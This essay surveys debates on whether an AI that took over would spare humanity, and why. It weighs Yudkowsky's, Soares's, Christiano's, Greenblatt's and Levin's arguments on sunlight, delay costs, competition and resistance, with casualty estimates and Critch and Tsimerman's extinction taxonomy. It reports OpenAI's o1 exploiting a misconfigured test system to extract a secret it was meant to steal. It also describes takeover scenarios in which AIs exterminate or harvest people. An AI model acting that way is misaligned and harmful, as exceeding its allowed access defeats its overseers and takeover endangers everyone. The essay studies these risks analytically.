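Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the Sun's light instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He argues that companies train AIs to keep trying until they solve hard problems, and would replace one that was content with a single solar panel. His example is OpenAI's o1. During a security test in 2024, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 found a badly configured part of the testing system, started the program itself, and made it print the secret o1 was supposed to steal. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would keep gathering energy that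 no task required. His better argument is that if there are many superintelligences, one that never stops expanding is enough to take all the sunlight, unless the others restrain it.

Readers replied that Arnault is an odd example because he does give money away. One estimated his gifts at about $100 million, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that "if he wanted to" matters far more than how rich he is. Both points are right, but they make the dispute about what the AI wants rather than the size of the Sun.

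Another reader said that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. But this helps only if the AI sees a moral difference between taking and not giving. The writer Gwern Branwen took Yudkowsky's side with a satire in which a later AI asks why it should save a planet for humans when thousands of earlier AI models could make the same claim. The AI adds that people have driven many species to extinction, and that their national parks are scraps of low-value land kept mostly for their own enjoyment. One reply was that the Earth is probably no bigger a share of the planets' mass than national parks are of the Earth's land, so the AI would be giving up no larger a share than people already do. Another was that humans, unlike those earlier models, started the process, though an AI might not care about that either.

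Keeping people alive would take much less sunlight than the Earth receives. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone. Crops store only about 1% of the light they receive, so growing the food would take around 80,000 gigawatts of light. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, or roughly 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth now. An AI that cared a little about people might therefore keep them in lit shelters and still take nearly all the sunlight.

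### The cost of waiting

For an AI with plans beyond the solar system, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's growth by closer to a month than a year. He considered this delay far more important than the energy in living things, and thought that pollution and climate damage from rapid industrial growth were a more plausible danger than collectors around the Sun.

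A rough calculation supports his estimate that sparing people would cost between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. The part of the universe that a spacecraft leaving now could ever reach has a radius of about 16 billion light years. An AI that leaves one year late, at nearly the speed of light, loses a shell one light year thick. As a share of the total volume, that is

3 / (16 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

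or one part in 5 billion. A month's delay costs it about one part in 60 billion.

Christiano's argument about slight preferences therefore applies to the time an AI would lose by sparing people, as well as to the atoms it would give up. He adds that people who expect AI to advance very suddenly should expect an even shorter delay, perhaps hours or days, because an AI that can build everything quickly can also build shelters quickly. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their view of AI progress implies that saving people would delay an AI unusually little.

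He thinks many plausible AIs would care at least a little about the civilisation that made them, because minds tend to have messy preferences. He still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50%. Soares answers that his argument was only about an AI that doesn't care at all. He also thinks an AI with a slight interest in people would probably make something it liked better, just as people who wanted to protect nature might redesign it to remove animal suffering. Such an AI could preserve an improved copy of humanity and let the original die.

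### How Greenblatt reaches his estimates

Greenblatt uses similar reasoning in his work for Redwood Research. He estimates that if a takeover happened, half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He reaches these figures by estimating the deaths from each of three causes.

Most of the risk of extinction comes from industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people, or other powerful beings, such as aliens they expect to meet, might reward them for it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8).

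He then lowers his estimate of the risk for two reasons. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on them, and the AIs might not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation, including in the extinction cases |
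| AIs that want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

If the causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That makes extinction about 22% likely, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

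The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes agreed with the structure of the argument but put that chance at 10 to 15%. At 15%, the chance that the motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 12%, and industrial expansion would probably kill most people. The commenter thought a preference left over from training was only about 1% likely, because if developers could get an AI to care about people that reliably, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Greenblatt thinks a weak, partly accidental preference is much easier to produce than full alignment. That seems reasonable, since today's models learn from a lot of human writing about not hurting people, but nobody has seen such a preference last in an AI that no longer depended on human approval.

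His figures also count people as survivors if they end up in shelters on a planet with no living oceans. The estimates are therefore too optimistic for anyone who takes survival to mean something like their present life.

### Impatient AIs and competing AIs

Waiting loses an AI very little only if it values a galaxy in ten billion years as much as one now. If it instead valued anything a year away 5% less, much as human investors do, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of what it wants. That is more than 200 million times the loss without a discount, which is one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt says that caring slightly about humans would no longer be enough to make an AI wait if a month's delay lost it more than about one part in a million. A discount of only about 0.001% a year would produce a loss that large.

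He replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they want would have lost its value by the time they won, and that they would be more willing to make deals with people. This reply works for very impatient AIs, but for an AI that discounts the future at 5% a year, a takeover that took five years would be worth nearly 80% as much as an immediate one, so it would have almost as much reason to attempt it. Moderate impatience seems to be the weakest point in the argument from small costs.

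Even a patient AI falls behind its competitors if it waits. If industry doubles every year, an AI that stops for a month to move people into shelters ends up about 6% smaller than rivals that carry on. If industry doubles every month, the same pause leaves the AI half their size, which could decide a war. Binder makes a similar point about countries. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other consumes half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about his work, he argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to stick to slow growth.

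The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to wait, so that none fell behind. Each would need to check that the others had stopped, but factories and solar fields are easy to see. Greenblatt therefore counts competition as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate. Christiano worries more about wars between AIs.

### From caring slightly to doing something

An AI could prefer that people live and still let them die. One of Greenblatt's readers compared this to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. Roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and an AI would lose about four of them if it delayed by a year. An AI that cared a little about people could easily value those four galaxies more than people's survival.

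Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means being willing to give up roughly a billionth of one's resources, however much that billionth could be used for. He thinks people often care in this way. Few people who already had billions of galaxies would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more. This clarification makes his 85% harder to accept, because it requires the AI to respect people who already exist rather than only add up what it could build from the available matter.

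Even an AI that is willing to spend resources on sparing humans might fail to do it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing goals that take few resources but are unrelated to their main business. A company may want to protect a rare beetle on its building site and still crush it because nobody has the job of checking. He thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely in an AI running a huge industrial project, and it does seem less likely with eight billion people, who can speak, than with beetles.

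The AI might also care about something close to people but not quite the same, in which case people could survive but live badly. A reader of Yudkowsky's post warned that a force strong enough to make an AI care could make it care far too much about a distorted version of us, such as people locked in permanent artificial pleasure.

### Whether people would fight back

Levin, another critic of Greenblatt's estimates, thinks people probably wouldn't die passively while industry spread around them. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight as hard as they could. Either they would win before the AI became too strong, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die as a by-product and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to avoid killing them during its takeover, but not enough to mind killing them afterwards.

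He therefore expects an AI takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone, and thinks that about 89% of people would die on average. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Societies can fail similarly, because hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until something overwhelms them, and then deaths rise very quickly. He adds that AIs may not weigh trade-offs as calmly as these arguments assume, since today's models often misbehave by slipping into confused or malicious roles.

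Levin is probably right that people would resist, but that doesn't mean the AI would exterminate them. An AI with enough industry to heat the oceans could easily disarm people, and if it cared slightly about them, it would have a reason to do that instead of killing them. His comparison to airline passengers is also flawed, because passengers share one hull while people live in very different conditions around the world. Rising heat would kill people in the tropics well before it killed people in Scandinavia, and an AI that was slow to build shelters might save some regions and lose others. His objection is more convincing for the years before the AI is overwhelmingly strong, when people could still threaten it and it might use weapons to stop them.

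In that case, deaths that began as a by-product would become deliberate, and Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy shows how small the difference is. They sort every way that AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, who. The five categories are killing that nobody intended, and killing intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI itself. If a case fits more than one category, they put it in the first that applies.

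Each category has its own story. In one, countries let drones guard their borders under automatic retaliation rules, and a small incident grows into a world war. In another, a robotics company at war with governments uses a biological weapon. In a third, a small group that wants everyone dead rehearses its attack in simulated worlds. In the fifth story, AIs and their human allies win a war. The AIs keep the survivors comfortable until machines can run the economy alone, then harvest the biosphere, including people, for fuel and building materials.

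In the story about farmland, the machines kill some people who rebel, but Critch and Tsimerman still classify the story as unintentional because most people starve. If a rebellion on the scale Levin expects led the AIs to kill nearly everyone, the story would belong in the category of killing intended by AI, even though it began with solar panels rather than an attack.
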